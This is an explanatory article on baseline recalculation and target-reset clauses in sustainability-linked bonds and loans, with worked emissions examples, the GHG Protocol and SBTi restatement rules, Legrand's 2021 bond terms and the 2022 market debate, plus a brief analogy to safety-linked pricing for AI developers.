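# Baseline recalculation and target-reset clauses in sustainability-linked financing, and what they imply for AI safety terms

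## What sustainability-linked debt is and why its targets get changed

Sustainability-linked debt is borrowing whose cost depends partly on whether the borrower meets a stated environmental or social target. For example, a company that promises to cut its greenhouse gas emissions by 2030 may have to pay a higher interest rate if it fails. The borrower can usually spend the money for any purpose, unlike money from green bonds and green loans, which must go to particular green projects. The two main forms, sustainability-linked bonds and sustainability-linked loans, usually run for several years. In that time companies buy and sell businesses, measurement methods improve and governments change the law, so many contracts let the parties change the starting figure, the measurement method or the target itself after signing.

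A lender could likewise base the price of an AI developer's loan on the developer's safety results. Such a loan would also need rules for changing its measures, because the models, the tests and the company would all change before the loan fell due. Sustainability-linked contracts show how such rules work in practice.

### Bonds, loans and the parties to them

A bond is a debt that an issuer, usually a company or a government, divides into many equal pieces and sells to investors. The bondholders receive interest (the coupon) at fixed intervals and get their money back on a set date (the maturity). There may be thousands of bondholders, and they change as the bonds trade, so the issuer often appoints a trustee, a firm that represents them as a group and receives the issuer's formal notices.

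In a syndicated loan, a group of banks lends under a single contract. One firm, the agent, passes payments and notices between the borrower and the lenders. The interest rate is a market reference rate plus a margin that the borrower negotiates with the banks. Many sustainability-linked loans in the UK are revolving credit facilities, which a company can draw on, repay and draw on again.

Targets are generally easier to change in a loan than in a bond, because a borrower knows its banks and can open talks with them, whereas a bond issuer has to deal with many scattered investors. *A Borrower's Guide to Sustainability-Linked Loan Terms* (2023), which the law firm Slaughter and May wrote for the Association of Corporate Treasurers, describes bond terms as relatively inflexible once set and notes that lenders generally understand the borrower's business better than bond investors do. How many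 lenders or bondholders must agree to a change depends on the contract.

### How a target affects the price

Suppose a cement maker emitted 1,000,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2024. In 2025 it sells a ten-year bond for €500 million with a coupon of 4%, and it promises to emit 30% less in 2030 than in 2024. The key performance indicator (KPI) is the quantity the contract measures, here tonnes emitted in a year. The 2024 figure is the baseline. The sustainability performance target (SPT) is the level the company must reach, here 700,000 tonnes in 2030. The contract also has to define a perimeter, meaning the companies, sites and activities whose emissions count.

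If the cement maker emits more than 700,000 tonnes in 2030, the coupon rises to 4.25%. This increase, called the step-up, costs the company €1.25 million a year, or €5 million over the four remaining annual payments. Ordinary interest over the life of the bond is €200 million. The example is invented, but the size of the step-up is typical. De Witte (2026) reports in *Is it time to regulate sustainability-linked bonds?* that step-ups in the EU cluster at 25 basis points, or a quarter of a percentage point, and that issuers can repay some of the bonds before the target date.

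Under the *Sustainability-Linked Bond Principles* (2024), a voluntary code from the International Capital Market Association (ICMA), the contract names a date on which the parties compare the KPI with the target. An external verifier, such as an auditor or an environmental consultant, then checks the figure. The issuer publishes the result and notifies the trustee. If the company missed the target, the higher coupon starts to accrue from a date fixed in advance. The code treats external verification as necessary. It also recommends a second party opinion before the sale, in which an independent firm judges whether the KPI matters to the business and whether the target goes beyond what the company would have done anyway.

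Loans have more frequent targets than bonds, which often have only one in their whole life. The *Sustainability-Linked Loan Principles* (2025), the equivalent code of the Loan Market Association (LMA), call for a target for each year of the loan unless the parties have a strong reason to do otherwise. If the cement maker also had a €400 million loan at a margin of 1.5%, the contract might require 950,000 tonnes in 2026, 900,000 in 2027 and so on. Meeting the year's target might lower the margin by 0.025 percentage points, and missing it might raise the margin by the same amount. This change, called the margin adjustment, would be worth €100,000 a year on a fully drawn loan. Real adjustments are small too. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) called them "de minimis" in *The sustainability-linked loans market* (2025), a letter to banks.

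Syndicated loans often also have a sustainability coordinator, usually a bank in the syndicate, that helps the borrower choose KPIs and targets and answers the other lenders' questions about them. *Governance of sustainability-linked products* (2025), a statement of good practice from the Financial Markets Standards Board (FMSB), warns that the borrower and the coordinator may settle the KPIs before the other banks see them, which leaves those banks little influence and sometimes little time. The FCA has seen more loans with several coordinators, and market participants told it that the added debate leads to more demanding targets.

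### Three kinds of change

The cement maker's promise depends on comparing 2024 with 2030. The comparison is fair only if both figures cover the same plants and use the same method, and either can change over six years. The target itself may also stop making sense. ICMA therefore names three kinds of material change that can follow the sale of a bond: changes to the perimeter, to the method of calculating the KPI, and to the calibration of the target.

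The first case is a change in the perimeter. In 2027 the cement maker buys a competitor whose kilns emitted 400,000 tonnes in 2024. Its 2030 figure will include those kilns but its baseline does not, so it would almost certainly miss the target even if no kiln had become dirtier. Adding those 400,000 tonnes to the baseline is a legitimate remedy. It raises the baseline to 1,400,000 tonnes and the target, still a 30% cut, to 980,000 tonnes.

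A company can also use the perimeter in bad faith, for example by leaving the baseline unchanged after a sale. It could sell a plant that emits 200,000 tonnes to a buyer who keeps it running, hold the baseline at 1,000,000, and count the sale as two-thirds of the promised cut. ICMA's *Sustainability-Linked Bond Principles Related Questions* (2023) accept that issuers may meet targets by buying or selling businesses. They ask the issuer to disclose how much such deals contributed and, where it can, how it tried to ensure that the new owner has a credible plan for the assets. Those disclosures help investors judge the result, but a target met through such a sale still counts as met unless the contract requires the company to restate the baseline afterward.

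A change of method or data source raises similar questions. Companies calculate much of their emissions from fuel records and standard conversion factors. If better data show that the cement maker's kilns always emitted 5% more than the factors implied, the company has a good reason to correct both the 2024 and the 2030 figures. A self-serving company could adopt a lower factor for 2030 without changing the 2024 figure. It could also compare several acceptable methods and pick the one that makes its emissions appear to have fallen most. This would be harder to detect because the choice might be defensible on technical grounds.

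When a company's perimeter or method changes, it needs to recalculate its baseline so that earlier and later figures cover the same perimeter and use the same method. The target in tonnes may change, but the company must still make a 30% cut by 2030.

A reset changes what the company must achieve, by altering the target or replacing the KPI. The cement maker's required cut might fall from 30% to 20%, or its deadline might move to 2033. A reset is most clearly legitimate when the target has become too easy. If the company reached 700,000 tonnes in 2027, the bond would give it no incentive to cut further unless the target were made tougher. The FMSB advises borrowers with long-dated debt to consider an update in this situation. It also holds that when the parties to a loan use a rendez-vous clause, which lets them update KPIs and targets after signing, the new targets should be no less ambitious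 than the old ones. A reset is self-serving when the company sees in 2029 that it is going to miss its target and asks for an easier one before anyone can measure the failure.

Replacing the KPI can have the same effect less visibly. Say the cement maker produced 1.25 million tonnes of cement in 2024 and emitted 0.8 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of cement. It then changes its KPI from total emissions to emissions per tonne. By 2030 the new KPI has improved by 25%, to 0.6, but output has grown to 1.75 million tonnes, so total emissions have risen by 5%, to 1.05 million tonnes. ICMA permits both kinds of measure but recommends that issuers state climate targets in both forms where feasible, which would reveal the rise in total emissions.

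The industry's terms do not clearly separate recalculation from reset. ICMA uses "recalculation" for changes to KPIs and targets as well as baselines. Its possible triggers include corrected data, acquisitions, force majeure (events outside anyone's control) and changes in "market practice", which is much vaguer than the others. Some changes are also hard to classify. Emissions by a company's suppliers and customers (Scope 3) are usually the larger share of its total, and de Witte notes that targets often leave them out. A company whose target did include them could describe dropping some of them as a refinement of method, although it would then have committed to much less than before. A better test than the clause's label is therefore whether meeting the target would take the same effort after the change.

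### Who checks a change, and who gains from it

A bond's terms fix its KPIs and targets on the day of issue, and ICMA explains that the issuer can change them later only if the terms expressly allow it. Both the ICMA and LMA codes require a verifier to check performance against the target, but neither requires an external review when the perimeter, method or target changes materially. ICMA only encourages issuers to seek one, and the LMA says borrowers "may" do so. A verifier could therefore correctly confirm that a company met its target even if nobody outside the deal had examined that target since it changed.

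Borrowers have only a modest financial reason to bend the rules, and probably a stronger reputational one. Borrowers told the FCA in 2023 that they worried about the scrutiny they would face if they disclosed a missed target. Many banks count sustainability-linked loans towards their own sustainable-finance goals, and they want to keep the borrower as a client, so both sides may prefer quietly resetting a target to recording a miss.

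However, the FCA reported in 2025 that some banks had refused to structure loans around weak targets, and that banks had occasionally declassified loans, removing their sustainability-linked label. It also knew of borrowers that had missed their targets but still wanted to keep the structure when they refinanced. Those companies evidently found a miss bearable, and the FCA believes ambitious targets should lead to some misses.

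### The size of the market

Sustainability-linked debt grew quickly until about 2021 and has since shrunk. According to De Witte, EU issuance of sustainability-linked bonds has fallen by more than two-thirds since its 2021 peak. In 2025 these bonds made up about 0.8% of the money EU issuers raised through bonds, compared with 15.8% for green bonds. The *Sustainable Finance Report* (2026) from the Association for Financial Markets in Europe (AFME) records European issuance of €0.52 billion in the first quarter of 2026, almost 90% less than a year earlier. The contracts already signed offer more material to study. ABN AMRO's *Sustainability-linked bond market at a crossroads* counts €257 billion of bonds from 400 issuers since 2019, with a record number of targets expected to fall due in 2025.

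Loans make up most of the market, but estimates of their volume differ widely because many deals are private. Environmental Finance data used by Byrne in *Sustainable Lending Weathers Market Slowdown* imply about $390 billion of sustainability-linked loans in 2025. There were 486 deals, 42% fewer than in 2024. ING's *Global sustainable finance 2026* puts sustainability-linked bonds and loans together at just over 10% of sustainable debt in 2025. That implies a combined total of less than half Byrne's figure for loans alone, though ING thinks its data understate loans. For the first half of 2026, ING reports just over $60 billion of bonds and loans combined, down 54% from a year earlier. Outsiders know even less about the terms of the loans, and the data Byrne uses include the KPIs for only about 46% of the loans on record.

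Byrne attributes the fall in lending partly to fear of greenwashing accusations and partly to compliance costs that often exceed the saving on interest. Some borrowers in the United States have gone further than resetting targets and removed them from existing agreements. Barbati, in *Global Sustainable Finance*, names Oncor, Dominion Energy, Micron and CBRE among those that did so in 2025. In April 2026, Ford removed sustainability-linked pricing from $18 billion of revolving credit facilities.

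## How restating a baseline changes the result

Sustainability-linked contracts usually take their rules for restating the baseline from the Greenhouse Gas Protocol (GHG Protocol) and the Science Based Targets initiative (SBTi). The GHG Protocol writes one of the most widely used standards for counting a company's emissions. SBTi, a UK charity, checks companies' targets against climate science, and more than 11,000 companies have set targets with it. Both have been revising their rules, so a bond or loan signed today may outlast the version it refers to.

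### When a company must restate

The GHG Protocol's Corporate Standard requires a company to restate its base-year emissions after significant structural changes, changes in method or data, or the discovery of errors. The World Resources Institute and the World Business Council for Sustainable Development developed the standard, and its current edition dates from 2004.

A structural change, such as a merger, purchase or sale, moves an emitting activity from one company to another. The transfer itself doesn't change total emissions, so the activity's base-year emissions move with it. In one of the standard's examples, a company has three units that each emit 25 tonnes in the base year, for a total of 75. Each unit's emissions grow to 30 tonnes, and the company then sells one unit. Its remaining 60 tonnes look like a 20% cut from the original baseline. Removing the sold unit lowers the baseline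 to 50 tonnes, which makes the same 60 tonnes a 20% increase.

Organic growth and decline do not change the baseline. If a company raises its output, or opens or closes a plant, emissions to the atmosphere change, and the change counts for or against the company. It can therefore count the closure of a plant towards its target, but not the sale of the same plant.

In GHG Protocol's *Corporate Standard Meeting Minutes* (2026), however, a member of the working group revising the Corporate Standard noted that guidance under the International Financial Reporting Standards (IFRS) advises against restating earlier emissions after structural changes. A borrower could then have one baseline in its annual report and another in its loan agreement.

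### The 5% threshold and the state of the revisions

Restating a baseline costs money, partly because an outside firm may have to check the new figures, so companies do it only for changes above a significance threshold. The 2004 standard leaves the threshold to each company, which discloses it and applies it consistently, to increases as well as decreases. The verifier confirms only that the company followed its own policy. The standard gives the example of a Californian registry that used 10%.

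The familiar 5% figure comes from SBTi. WBCSD pointed out in a white paper that SBTi's earlier rule did not specify whether the 5% applied to one category of emissions, to everything the target covered or to the company's total. SBTi released Version 2.0 of its *Corporate Net-Zero Standard* in June 2026, and it takes effect on 1 February 2027. This version applies the test separately to Scope 1 (emissions from the company's own operations), Scope 2 (emissions from generating the electricity and heat it buys) and Scope 3. If changes cumulatively alter the base-year total of any scope by 5% or more, the company must restate its baseline and send the new one to SBTi for review. Companies in the stricter of SBTi's two categories must also obtain independent assurance of the new figures.

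The GHG Protocol may adopt the same figure, but only as a recommendation. Under the draft wording in GHG Protocol's *Corporate Standard Technical Working Group Full TWG Meeting #8* (2026), companies "should" set their thresholds at 5% or less of each scope. In an indicative poll on 4 August 2026, 24 of 35 working group members supported this, six opposed it and five abstained.

GHG Protocol plans to publish the final text in the fourth quarter of 2028. In its *Phase 1 Progress Update* (2025), it promised a full draft for public consultation in mid-2026. But in July 2026, its *Consolidated Standard Development Plan* (2026) merged the revision into a single standard, to be published jointly with the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). GHG Protocol now plans to consult in the second quarter of 2027. As of December 2026, the 5% threshold is therefore an SBTi rule but still only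 a GHG Protocol proposal. A contract can also set its own threshold, and some loan forms have separate tests of what counts as material.

### A borrower that misses by four points

Suppose a large cement maker emitted 10.0 million tonnes (Mt) in 2024 and promised its lenders a 30% cut by 2030, to 7.0 Mt. It emits 7.4 Mt in 2030, a 26% cut, so it misses the target. The table shows how the result would change if the company had bought or sold a business before the test.

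| Deal | 2030 emissions | Cut from original baseline | Restated baseline | Cut from restated baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.4 Mt | 26% | 10.0 Mt | 26% |
| Buys a firm that went from 4.0 to 2.4 Mt | 9.8 Mt | 2% | 14.0 Mt | 30% |
| Sells a plant that went from 2.0 to 1.8 Mt | 5.6 Mt | 44% | 8.0 Mt | 30% |
| Sells a plant that went from 2.0 to 0.8 Mt | 6.6 Mt | 34% | 8.0 Mt | 17.5% |

Without restatement, the purchase makes the borrower appear to have cut almost nothing, and selling the plant whose emissions fell from 2.0 to 1.8 Mt makes the borrower look far better than it is. Restatement corrects both distortions, but the borrower then meets its target exactly in both cases, even though none of its remaining plants has cut emissions any further.

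The reason is that the restated cut is an average. Let B be the baseline of the borrower's original business and c its percentage cut, and let B′ and c′ be the same quantities for the firm it buys. Together the two businesses have cut Bc + B′c′ tonnes from a combined baseline of B + B′, so:

restated cut after a purchase = (Bc + B′c′) / (B + B′)

Here the result is (10.0 × 26% + 4.0 × 40%) / 14.0, or 30%, which is the average of the two businesses' cuts, weighted by their baselines. For a sale, the plus signs become minus signs, so selling a plant that had cut only 10% gives (10.0 × 26% − 2.0 × 10%) / 8.0, which is also 30%.

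Correct restatement therefore removes the effect of size but not the effect of composition. If the acquired firm had also cut its emissions by 26%, the borrower's result would stay at 26% however large the firm was. But buying a business that has cut more than the borrower raises the borrower's result, and so does selling one that has cut less. The more the acquired firm has cut, the smaller it can be. A firm with a baseline of 1.33 Mt would be enough if it had cut its emissions by 60%.

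The same rule explains the last row of the table, where the borrower sells its best performer and its cut falls to 17.5%. A member of the GHG Protocol's working group objected that companies lose the credit for cuts they made at plants they later sell. The Protocol's staff replied that restatement exists to make changes in reported emissions reflect actual changes, rather than changes in what the company includes. That is a good answer for sales, but it works less well for purchases. The acquired firm's cut was real, but the firm may have made all of it before the borrower owned it. Lenders could see this if the borrower published a separate cut for each business, but the 2004 standard makes it optional even to publish the original figures alongside the restated ones.

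A plant's age also matters. The 2004 standard allows a company to add an acquired plant to its baseline only if the plant existed in the base year. Suppose the borrower buys a plant that emits 0.6 Mt a year. If the plant emitted the same amount in 2024, the baseline rises to 10.6 Mt and the borrower's cut is 24.5%. If the plant opened in 2026, the baseline stays at 10.0 Mt and the cut is 20%. This is consistent, because the new plant added emissions after the base year. Still, the borrower would do better to buy the old plant to meet its target, even if the new one made far more cement for the same emissions.

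The date of a deal can also matter. The standard recommends restating both years in full even when a deal closes partway through a year, so the borrower could buy the 4.0 Mt firm on 1 December 2030 and still report a 30% cut. The GHG Protocol's draft keeps that recommendation but also lets companies count only the part of the year after the deal. With one month of the firm's emissions in each year, the cut would be 26.5%, missing the target. If the contract lets the borrower choose the method, the borrower can therefore decide whether it meets the target.

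### Changes too small to count

Suppose instead that the borrower sells a single plant that emitted 0.45 Mt in both years. That is 4.5% of the baseline, below the threshold, so the baseline stays at 10.0 Mt. Emissions fall from 7.4 to 6.95 Mt, which is 30.5% below the baseline, and the borrower meets its target. If it had restated the baseline to 9.55 Mt, the cut would have been 27.2%, and it would have missed the target.

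The possible error grows with the recalculation threshold. Under a 5% threshold, a borrower could sell plants that made up just under 5% of its baseline without restating that baseline. If it then reported a 30% cut, the like-for-like cut could be as low as 26.3%. Under a 10% threshold, that cut could be about 22%.

A borrower should not be able to avoid a restatement by splitting a large sale into several small ones, because both bodies count the cumulative effect of changes. The working group has not settled how to treat purchases and sales that offset each other, though one member favored netting them. If the borrower sold a plant with base-year emissions of 0.6 Mt and bought another with the same base-year emissions, the correct baseline would not change. However, the borrower might have swapped a plant whose emissions had not fallen for one whose emissions had fallen a great deal, and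 its lenders might not notice because there would be no restatement to report.

Applying the test to each scope separately creates another difficulty. Suppose the borrower's target covers Scopes 1 and 2 together, and its baseline consists of 9.4 Mt of Scope 1 emissions and 0.6 Mt of Scope 2. It sells a plant that accounts for 0.40 Mt of the Scope 1 baseline (4.3%) and 0.05 Mt of the Scope 2 baseline (8.3%). Under the GHG Protocol's draft, the borrower has to restate only Scope 2, so its baseline becomes 9.95 Mt and it still meets the target with a cut of 30.2%. SBTi's version 2.0 requires a company to restate its base-year inventory once any scope crosses the threshold. The cut is then 27.2%, and the borrower misses its target. One member of the working group called partial restatement inconsistent for structural changes, and this example supports that view.

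Outsourcing can leave a larger gap. Suppose the borrower stops making some of its own clinker, the main ingredient of cement, and buys it from a supplier. Making that clinker emitted 1.0 Mt in both years. Those emissions move from Scope 1 to Scope 3, outside the target. The 2004 standard generally does not require restatement if the company reports the outsourced emissions somewhere in its inventory, even though the target may not cover them. The borrower's measured cut would be 36%, compared with 28.9% on a restated baseline. The standard closes this gap only for companies that track each scope separately against its own base year. SBTi's version 2.0 makes shifts between scopes a reason to consider restating. In the GHG Protocol's poll, 30 of 36 members wanted such shifts reflected in the base year too, though only 19 wanted to make this mandatory.

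A member of the working group pointed out that even an error below the threshold may decide whether a company has met its target. For instance, a borrower that emitted 7.1 Mt in 2030 would narrowly miss its target, with a cut of 29%. If it then discovered that its 2024 figure was 1.5% too low, the correct baseline would be 10.15 Mt and it would just pass. A company must correct errors above the threshold but can also correct smaller ones, so it might correct only the small errors that help it, unless its policy rules this out. A lender could avoid the problem by requiring restatement whenever a change of any size would alter whether the company meets its target.

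### Missing records and new methods

The examples so far have used known 2024 emissions for the acquired firm. If its records are missing, the borrower has to estimate them. The GHG Protocol's draft recommends building a reliable inventory for a recent year and scaling it back with other data, such as production volumes. If the acquired firm produced the same amount of cement in 2024 as in 2030, scaling its 2030 emissions by output would give a 2024 figure of 2.4 Mt instead of the true 4.0 Mt, because the method doesn't account for the firm's efficiency gains since 2024. The combined baseline would be 12.4 Mt, and the borrower's cut would be 21% instead of 30%. Even a small disagreement over the estimate could decide the outcome, since 3.9 Mt would give a cut of 29.5%.

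If the company cannot make a reasonable estimate and the change is large, the draft allows it to move its base year forward. If an individual change is not significant, the company may acknowledge it without restating. This second option was the most controversial in the subgroup that drafted the text, because it leaves the figures for the two years calculated on different bases.

A change of method doesn't affect the percentage cut if it changes both years' figures by the same proportion. If new measurements show that the borrower emitted 8% more than it thought in both years, the figures become 10.8 and about 8.0 Mt, and the cut is still 26%. But if the borrower adopts a method that lowers its reported emissions by 6% and applies it only to 2030, that year's figure falls to 6.96 Mt and the borrower meets its target.

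A new method can also change the result even when the borrower applies it correctly to both years. Suppose coal accounted for 6.0 Mt of the borrower's emissions in 2024 and 3.0 Mt in 2030, and a better emission factor raises both figures by 10%. Total emissions become 10.6 and 7.7 Mt, and the cut rises from 26% to 27.4% because the new method gives more weight to coal, which the company was phasing out. A borrower can therefore benefit from choosing a favorable method even if it restates every year in full.

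The improved data often do not exist for the base year. WBCSD's white paper gives the example of a company that obtains carbon footprints for its suppliers' products but cannot get them for earlier years, and notes the lack of guidance on restating a baseline in that situation. The 2004 standard allows the company to estimate the missing figures, or to disclose the change each year without restating the baseline.

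SBTi's version 2.0 requires companies to assess deals and shifts between scopes whenever they occur, but new methods and errors only at the end of each five-year target cycle. If a loan with annual targets followed this timetable, its margin could change several times before anyone corrected the baseline.

A company must also choose a new base year for each SBTi cycle. This will generally be the most recent year with comprehensive data, according to *SBTi Corporate Net-Zero Standard 2.0*, a summary by the law firm Beveridge & Diamond. SBTi describes the move as "a continuation, not a reset", and it plans minimum progress criteria for companies that set new targets. In a long-dated bond, however, a new base year could mean that a borrower never has to make up part of a missed cut. If the borrower promised another 30% cut from its 2030 emissions of 7.4 Mt, its next target would be 5.18 Mt.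 If it had reached 7.0 Mt on time, the next target would have been 4.9 Mt. SBTi lets companies express a target relative to an earlier year if its reviewers confirm that the target is equally ambitious, and a contract could require the same.

### Intensity targets

A change in perimeter affects an intensity KPI, such as emissions per tonne of cement, differently from a total-emissions KPI. Suppose the borrower made 12.5 Mt of cement in both 2024 and 2030, and its emissions per tonne of cement fell from 0.80 to 0.592 tonnes, again a 26% cut. It then buys the firm whose emissions fell from 4.0 to 2.4 Mt, and which made 6.25 Mt of cement in each year. Without restatement, the combined company's intensity of 0.523 is 35% below the original baseline, and the borrower passes comfortably. Under a total-emissions KPI, the same purchase without restatement would show a cut of only 2%. Restating both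 emissions and output gives a 30% cut under either KPI.

A borrower with an intensity KPI can therefore gain from failing to restate after it buys a cleaner business. When it sells a plant, the effect depends on how the plant's intensity compares with that of the rest of the company. If the plant whose emissions fell from 2.0 to 1.8 Mt made 2.5 Mt of cement a year, its intensity in 2024 was 0.80, the same as the company's. Removing it from the baseline leaves the baseline intensity unchanged, so the borrower's cut is 30% with or without restatement. With a total-emissions KPI, the cut without restatement was 44%.

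Restating emissions but not revenue can produce a much larger error, and a member of the GHG Protocol's working group warned that companies do this. Suppose the borrower has annual revenue of €1.2 billion and the firm it buys has €0.6 billion, and neither figure changes over the period. If the borrower adds the firm's emissions but not its revenue to the baseline, emissions per euro appear to have fallen by 53% when the true cut is 30%. The GHG Protocol's draft would require both parts of the ratio to cover the same perimeter, and 31 of 35 members supported this, six of them with minor edits. Matching perimeters would not remove the effect of inflation, though. If prices rose by 20% and nothing else changed, emissions per euro of revenue would fall by 17%.

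This arithmetic can show which changes would turn a miss into a pass, but not how often borrowers make them or why. The interest saved, €5 million in total on the €500 million bond in the earlier example, seems too small to explain many acquisitions. Choosing a convenient estimate, threshold or restatement date costs almost nothing, so borrowers are more likely to get an undeserved pass that way. Evidence that they have done so would have to come from the contracts and from recorded restatements.

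## What sustainability-linked bond terms let issuers change

A bond issuer can choose a convenient estimate, threshold or restatement date only if the bond's terms leave that choice open. Within those terms, the recalculation policy sets when and how the issuer may restate the baseline. Despite its name, the policy may also let the issuer change the target, sometimes in the same sentence.

### Why issuers include a policy from the start

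Without a recalculation policy, an issuer that wants to change a KPI or target has to amend the bond through a consent solicitation, a formal request for bondholders to approve new terms. An issuer that writes a policy into the original documents avoids this step, according to Latham & Watkins' client briefing *Sustainability-Linked Bond Issuers Miss Sustainability Targets* (2023). When the firm published the briefing in May 2023, it had not yet seen any issuer ask investors to recalibrate a target.

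By buying the bond, investors agree to any later change that meets the policy's conditions, before anyone knows what the change will be. *Sustainability-Linked Bonds*, by another law firm, Mayer Brown, describes recalculation wording as accepted practice but stresses that it gives the issuer a right to change KPIs or targets unilaterally. The firm expects investors to scrutinize any use of that right.

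A bond without a recalculation policy is not always stricter. The issuer cannot lower its target after a bad year, but it also does not have to restate its baseline after selling a plant. That is how the cement maker's 30% cut came to look like 44%. To prevent this, bondholders need a policy that requires the issuer to restate. Latham & Watkins note that a policy may enable or require changes. An optional policy may be the worst for bondholders, because the issuer can restate after a purchase that would hurt its result and do nothing after a sale that helps.

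Many issuers also describe their approach to recalculation in a financing framework, a public document that sets out the KPIs and targets for all their sustainability-linked debt. Mayer Brown calls the framework primarily a marketing document and explains that bond terms do not normally incorporate it. The firm advises issuers to keep the two consistent. If they differ, bondholders generally have to rely on the bond's terms.

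### Legrand's clause

Legrand, a French maker of electrical equipment for buildings, sold €600 million of ten-year sustainability-linked bonds in October 2021. Legrand's *Prospectus dated 4 October 2021* (2021) sets two targets for the end of 2030: a 50% cut in Scope 1 and 2 emissions from 177,000 tonnes in 2019, and a 15% cut in Scope 3 emissions from 2.71 million tonnes. The coupon is 0.375%. For the bond's final year only, it rises by 0.25 percentage points if Legrand misses one target and by 0.5 points if it misses both. Missing both would cost Legrand €3 million, compared with €22.5 million of ordinary interest over ten years.

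Legrand's recalculation clause applies when a new method or data source significantly changes a KPI, baseline or target. It also applies when the group's perimeter changes materially through a purchase or sale, or when its "organic business development" changes. This last trigger goes beyond the GHG Protocol, which does not allow companies to recalculate baselines for organic growth. On a broad reading, Legrand could raise its baseline because its own factories had expanded. The word "material" clearly applies to changes in perimeter, but less clearly to organic development.

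Legrand does the recalculation itself, in good faith. Because the clause gives no percentage for "significant" or "material", Legrand also initially judges whether a change is large enough to count. It has even more freedom over smaller changes, because the terms define each KPI as the group's emissions "as calculated by the Issuer" and a new method with a modest effect does not trigger the clause. An external verifier gives limited assurance, a lighter check than a full audit, on the KPI figures each year. That would probably catch an arithmetic error, but not necessarily a favorable choice between two acceptable methods.

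Bondholders agree in advance to a recalculation, without consultation or a vote, if it meets three conditions:

- A second party opinion provider confirms that the change has no material adverse impact on the opinion originally given on Legrand's framework.
- SBTi has validated the updated emissions target.
- In Legrand's own opinion, the change has no adverse effect on the bondholders' interests.

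None of these conditions expressly requires the new target to be as ambitious as the old one. SBTi's validation comes closest, because SBTi is an outside body with published criteria, but it checks only whether a target meets those criteria. A company whose original target was well above SBTi's minimum could lower that target and still obtain validation.

The second party opinion has a similar weakness. It covers the whole framework, so a slightly easier target might not change the reviewer's overall judgment. Vigeo Eiris wrote the original opinion, but Legrand can appoint any other provider to assess the change. According to the prospectus, bondholders also have no recourse against the reviewer over the contents of its opinion.

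Legrand itself decides whether it has met the condition about bondholders' interests. The condition otherwise looks strict, since almost any easier target harms bondholders financially by making the step-up less likely. The prospectus is also inconsistent about the standard, because its section on risks refers to a "material adverse effect", whereas the clause itself refers to any adverse effect.

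Changes outside the clause go to a bondholder vote. For changes within it, Legrand must have its paying agent, the bank that handles payments on the bond, notify the holders. The clause sets no minimum notice period and does not require Legrand to keep reporting progress on the old basis. Legrand also makes a broader commitment outside the bond's terms to disclose reassessments of its KPIs that result from changes in method, baseline or scope, according to Sustainalytics' *Second-Party Opinion* (2024).

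Legrand used the clause in May 2024 to change both baselines and both targets, with effect from the day it published its notice to the bondholders. It had already replaced its 2021 second party opinion with a new one from May 2023. Sustainalytics compared the changes with the 2023 opinion, although the clause refers to the opinion "originally provided". If an issuer can update the point of comparison this way, it could make a series of small changes that each pass the test but together weaken the target considerably.

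Which companies Legrand counts can affect the result even if it never uses the clause. Legrand has up to 36 months to include a newly acquired company in its emissions figures, so the 2030 figure might omit a company bought in 2028. The delay gives Legrand time to collect reliable data and avoids a sudden jump in emissions, but the figure could cover a smaller group than the one that owes the money. The prospectus acknowledges that this treatment may not match investors' expectations.

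The terms are stricter about reporting. If Legrand does not publish its 2030 performance and the verifier's report within 180 days of the test date, the coupon rises as if it had missed both targets. Failing to restate a baseline after a sale triggers no such increase. Bondholders who thought Legrand should have restated would first have to show that the change was material, and the terms give no numerical threshold for that.

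### The 2022 dispute over restatement

Enel, an Italian electricity company, issued the first sustainability-linked bond. *SLB market considers KPI flex* (Lewis and Walsh, 2022), an article in the trade magazine IFR, reports that Enel's bond terms let it change targets unilaterally after major acquisitions or disposals. The article describes a dispute over whether other issuers should have similar rights. Some bankers called the proposed clause a "KPI restatement mechanism". They cited Enel and Legrand as precedents and were seeking investors' support for wording that the whole market could use.

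As one banker summarized the proposed bargain, issuers would accept the consequences of missing their targets but would be free to buy and sell businesses. A good argument for this is that a bond that does not let the issuer restate its baseline discourages it from buying high-emitting businesses that it could improve.

Arthur Krebbers, the head of corporate climate and ESG (environmental, social and governance) capital markets at NatWest Markets, saw the proposal as an extension of normal practice in loans. He said companies often ask their banks to adjust targets, so he was not surprised that they wanted the same flexibility in bonds, especially in industries with many mergers. But he also expected pushback against too much freedom to make unilateral changes from ESG investors, many of whom already doubted that the original targets were ambitious.

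The dispute took place in March 2022, soon after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Some issuers also wanted relief from the war's effects on energy supplies. Latham & Watkins later gave the example of government measures promoting domestic coal as a temporary substitute for Russian gas. Investors seemed more willing to accept resets for acquisitions, even though, unlike the war, acquisitions are a company's own choice. The banker warned that investors might answer "tough luck" to an issuer whose terms had not provided for such an event.

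The investors' position makes sense because restating a baseline after an acquisition keeps the required percentage cut the same, while lowering a target after an energy shock moves part of the cost from the issuer to the bondholders. Missing a target is not a default and usually raises the coupon only slightly, so most issuers could afford to record the miss and explain it. The argument for relief is stronger if a new law makes the target impossible to reach, but the issuer could still ask bondholders to vote.

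Barbara Calvi of Morgan Stanley Investment Management told Lewis and Walsh that she supported extending KPIs to cover more of a company's operations, but wanted to trace the previous KPI and see how the company would have progressed towards the original target. After the cement maker's acquisition, for example, investors would see the original business's 26% cut alongside the combined company's 30%. The issuer would already have most of the data, although separate figures would become harder to produce as it merged the two businesses' plants.

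Calvi also preferred issuers to seek bondholders' consent for material resets. Consent would give investors a veto, whereas tracing only informs them. But an issuer might fail to win approval for a fair correction, or might leave a distorted baseline in place to avoid a vote. Consent therefore suits a change in the required effort better than a routine restatement under fixed rules.

Ulf Erlandsson, the chief executive of the Anthropocene Fixed Income Institute, proposed compensating investors financially. He treated the issuer's right to change a KPI as an option whose value investors could estimate. Suppose investors thought Legrand had a 40% chance of missing one of its bond's targets, and a reset reduced this to 10%. A 0.25-point step-up for one year is worth €1.5 million, so the expected payment would fall from €600,000 to €150,000. The difference is €450,000, or €75 for each €100,000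 bond.

These probabilities are invented, and in practice the issuer would know much more about its chances than investors would. A payment this small would fully compensate bondholders, but a company could easily afford it, so the proposal would do little to discourage resets that weaken the environmental promise.

Lewis and Walsh describe another form of compensation, in which a bond automatically adopts any stricter target the company sets for the whole group. Bankers told them that at least one US company had agreed to this. Calvi likewise wanted bond targets to stay in line with a company's latest decarbonization plan, partly to avoid effects on the bond's price. Such a term would address targets that become too easy, which most issuers have little reason to raise themselves.

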